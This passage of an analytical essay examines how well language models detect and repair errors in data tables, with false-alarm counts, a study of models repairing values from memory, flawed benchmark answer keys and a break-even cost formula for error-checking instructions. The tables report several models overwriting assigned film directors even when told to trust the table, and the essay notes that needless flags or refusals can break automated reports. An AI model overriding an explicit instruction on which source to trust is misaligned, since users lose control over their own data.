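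Zhang and colleagues had 13 damaged tables in which human reviewers found no error that could affect the answer, so a perfect inspector would have reported nothing. The table shows how many of the 13 had at least one suspect row after five inspections.

| Model | Same row order each time | Rows shuffled each time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 8 | 10 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 11 | 10 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 5 | 3 |

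The rates range from 23% to 85%, despite an instruction in the prompt not to report a row merely for being unusual. Some of these reports may have been correct, because the tables contained planted damage that the reviewers judged irrelevant or couldn't verify. Thirteen tables are also too few to estimate a rate precisely.

Extra inspections added only a few false alarms. Among tables without relevant errors, Qwen reported something in about 65% after one shuffled inspection and in 77% after five. In tables with relevant errors, an average of about 72% of the rows Qwen listed contained one, however many inspections it made.

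If the model wrongly lists a row as suspect, its answer can still be right, because the multi-pass workflow has it verify each suspect row before changing anything. Across versions of the workflow, Qwen correctly answered 46 to 49 of the 53 questions about completely clean tables. It answered 49 correctly with the full version, which includes shuffled rows and detailed repair rules.

Whether the workflow lost any correct answers depends on how many questions Qwen answered correctly on the same 53 tables when it ran as a plain code agent. Zhang and colleagues don't report that number, but their totals limit what it could be. The plain agent answered 169 of the 313 questions correctly. The full workflow answered 203 correctly, 154 of them about damaged tables.

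In the worst case for the workflow, the plain agent got all 53 clean tables right and 116 of the 260 damaged ones. The workflow then got 4 fewer clean tables right (7.5 points) and 38 more damaged ones (14.6 points), so it breaks even when 34% of tables are damaged. If the plain agent got 49 or fewer clean tables right, the workflow had no net loss on clean tables and, apart from its cost, is worth using at any rate of damage. The workflow therefore improves Qwen's accuracy whenever more than about a third of tables have damage like that in *RADAR*, and possibly when far fewer do.

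Another result suggests a small loss from over-correction. Using code, Qwen got 98.1% right on tables that reviewers had repaired, when the prompt told it to make no further changes, and 92.5% right on clean tables, when the full workflow allowed changes. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap may have nothing to do with over-correction.

These figures don't measure the effect of *RADAR*'s basic warning, because the plain code agent had it too. The best evidence on the warning comes from the tests by Gu and colleagues, where o4-mini got a perfect score on 53 clean tables, so the warning can't have lowered its score. With so few tables, its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%.

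### Repairs from memory

A model can also over-correct by replacing a table's values with what it remembers from training. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027) tested how much models rely on memory when they clean data. They took public tables of hospitals, films and beers that contained known errors and replaced the real names with invented ones, but kept the errors and most of the other values in place.

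In 190 rows of the film table, the year column held three consecutive years instead of one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the correct year for 91% of the films when given their real names, but for only 18% when given invented names made of English words and the same three years. Always choosing the middle year would have been right 88% of the time.

The model was evidently recalling when the films came out. Neither the prompt nor the table specifies which of the three years to prefer, so it isn't fair to call the 18% a failure of reasoning. But the 18% shows that a high score on famous films is weak evidence of how well a model would repair a company's private records.

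Changing the names hurt DeepSeek's ability to work out correct values much more than its ability to detect errors. Most of the errors in the hospital table were letters or digits replaced by an "x". With names made of meaningless syllables, DeepSeek's F1 for detecting errors in names, addresses and similar columns fell from 1.0 to 0.73, while its F1 for repairing them fell from 0.88 to 0.16.

Memory can also make a model change values it should keep. Yang and colleagues deliberately gave films the wrong directors, such as Stanley Kubrick for *Taken*, and counted the input table's version as correct. The next table shows how often models replaced the assigned director with the real one, among films whose director they knew.

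| Model | Told to clean the table | Told to trust the table over outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 57 of 57 | 10 of 57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 of 57 | 23 of 57 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 53 of 57 | 0 of 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 of 57 | 12 of 57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37 of 53 | 32 of 53 |

It is hard to fault the models for the middle column, since most people who ask for a table to be cleaned would want to know that Kubrick didn't direct *Taken*. The last column is more worrying, because four of the five models still overwrote values when the prompt specified which source to trust.

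Saying which source takes priority stopped GPT-6.1-Sol from making any of these changes and greatly reduced them in three other models, as the drop between the columns shows. The harm would be greatest where the table is newer than the model's training data, as when a hospital has changed its name or a company has a new director. An instruction to fix errors without such a rule could then lead the model to restore the old value. Famous films are an extreme case, however. With the ordinary cleaning prompt, no model replaced more than 14% of the assigned cities for hospitals and breweries.

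A benchmark's own answers can be wrong too, which distorts the count of false alarms. In the hospital data, the supposedly correct version puts Helen Keller Memorial Hospital in the wrong county. Three models corrected the county in some rows and lost marks for it.

The opposite mistake inflated the score of the cleaning system TabClean on Rayyan, a table of biomedical articles. Most of the supposed errors in that table are dates. Where the table has 1/1/13, for example, the reference version has 1/13/01, apparently because a spreadsheet had garbled the format. Yang and colleagues checked 44 of these dates against the medical database PubMed. The original year was right in 42 cases, and the "corrected" year was wrong in 43. About 94% of the repairs credited to TabClean were conversions of this kind, so its repair score on this table came mostly from damaging sound data.

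### When one mistake costs more than the other

The simple break-even rate treats every wrong answer as equally bad. Let r be the cost of missing an error divided by the cost of spoiling a sound answer. The instruction then pays when p is greater than

h / (rg + h).

These are the break-even rates for GPT-5.4's gain of 9.1 points, with the same assumed losses as before:

| Cost of a missed error | Loss of 1 point on clean tables | Loss of 3 points on clean tables |
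|---|---|---|
| 10 times that of a spoiled answer | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| The same | 9.9% | 24.8% |
| A tenth of that of a spoiled answer | 52.4% | 76.7% |

Whether the instruction is worth using here depends more on how bad a missed error is compared with a spoiled answer than on the exact loss. If a missed error is ten times worse, the instruction is worth using even when only one table in thirty is damaged, but if a spoiled answer is ten times worse, most of the tables would have to be damaged to justify it.

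A model that accepts misinformation in a question may build on it, so a missed error can do serious harm. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) asked three models questions in German that falsely placed politicians at rival parties' conferences. One question was whether the far-right AfD resented its co-leader Tino Chrupalla holding a language course at a conference of the centre-right CDU. Llama 3 8B replied that it did, and added that some AfD members had criticised the course as cooperation with a party they reject. GPT-4o accepted the false claims in 10% of its replies and Mistral 7B in 92%. These models are old. The test also had no sound questions, so it illustrates missed errors but can't show how often checking could spoil sound inputs before the harm outweighed the gain.

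How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the model does next. If it answers the question and adds that one fare looks unusually high, the reader loses a few seconds. If it refuses to answer, an automated report may fail to run. If it silently drops a genuine 95-dollar fare, the user gets a wrong average and has no reason to suspect it, which is about as bad as missing a real error. An instruction to report suspect values without changing them should have a lower break-even rate than one to fix them, although someone else must then make the repairs.

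Even harmless objections become a problem if most of them are wrong. With the mild warning in *PremiseSQL*, the models detected 67% of flawed questions and judged 17% of sound ones invalid. If 13% of questions were flawed, as in the WildChat sample, only about 37% of the models' objections would be justified. Users might then stop reading the objections, and the instruction would lose much of its benefit.

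Checking adds tokens and waiting time on every input, damaged or not. If this burden is k, measured in spoiled answers per 100 inputs, the condition becomes p > (h + k) / (rg + h). Suppose the extra tokens and waiting time for 200 questions are as bad as one spoiled answer, so k is 0.5. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and checking causes a one-point loss on clean tables, the break-even rate for GPT-5.4 rises from 9.9% to 14.9%.

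An organisation can also raise p by giving the instruction only for files that are more likely to be damaged. This keeps most of the gain and avoids most of the loss. Files typed by hand or just imported from another system are probably damaged more often than a table that has passed through the same tested program for years.
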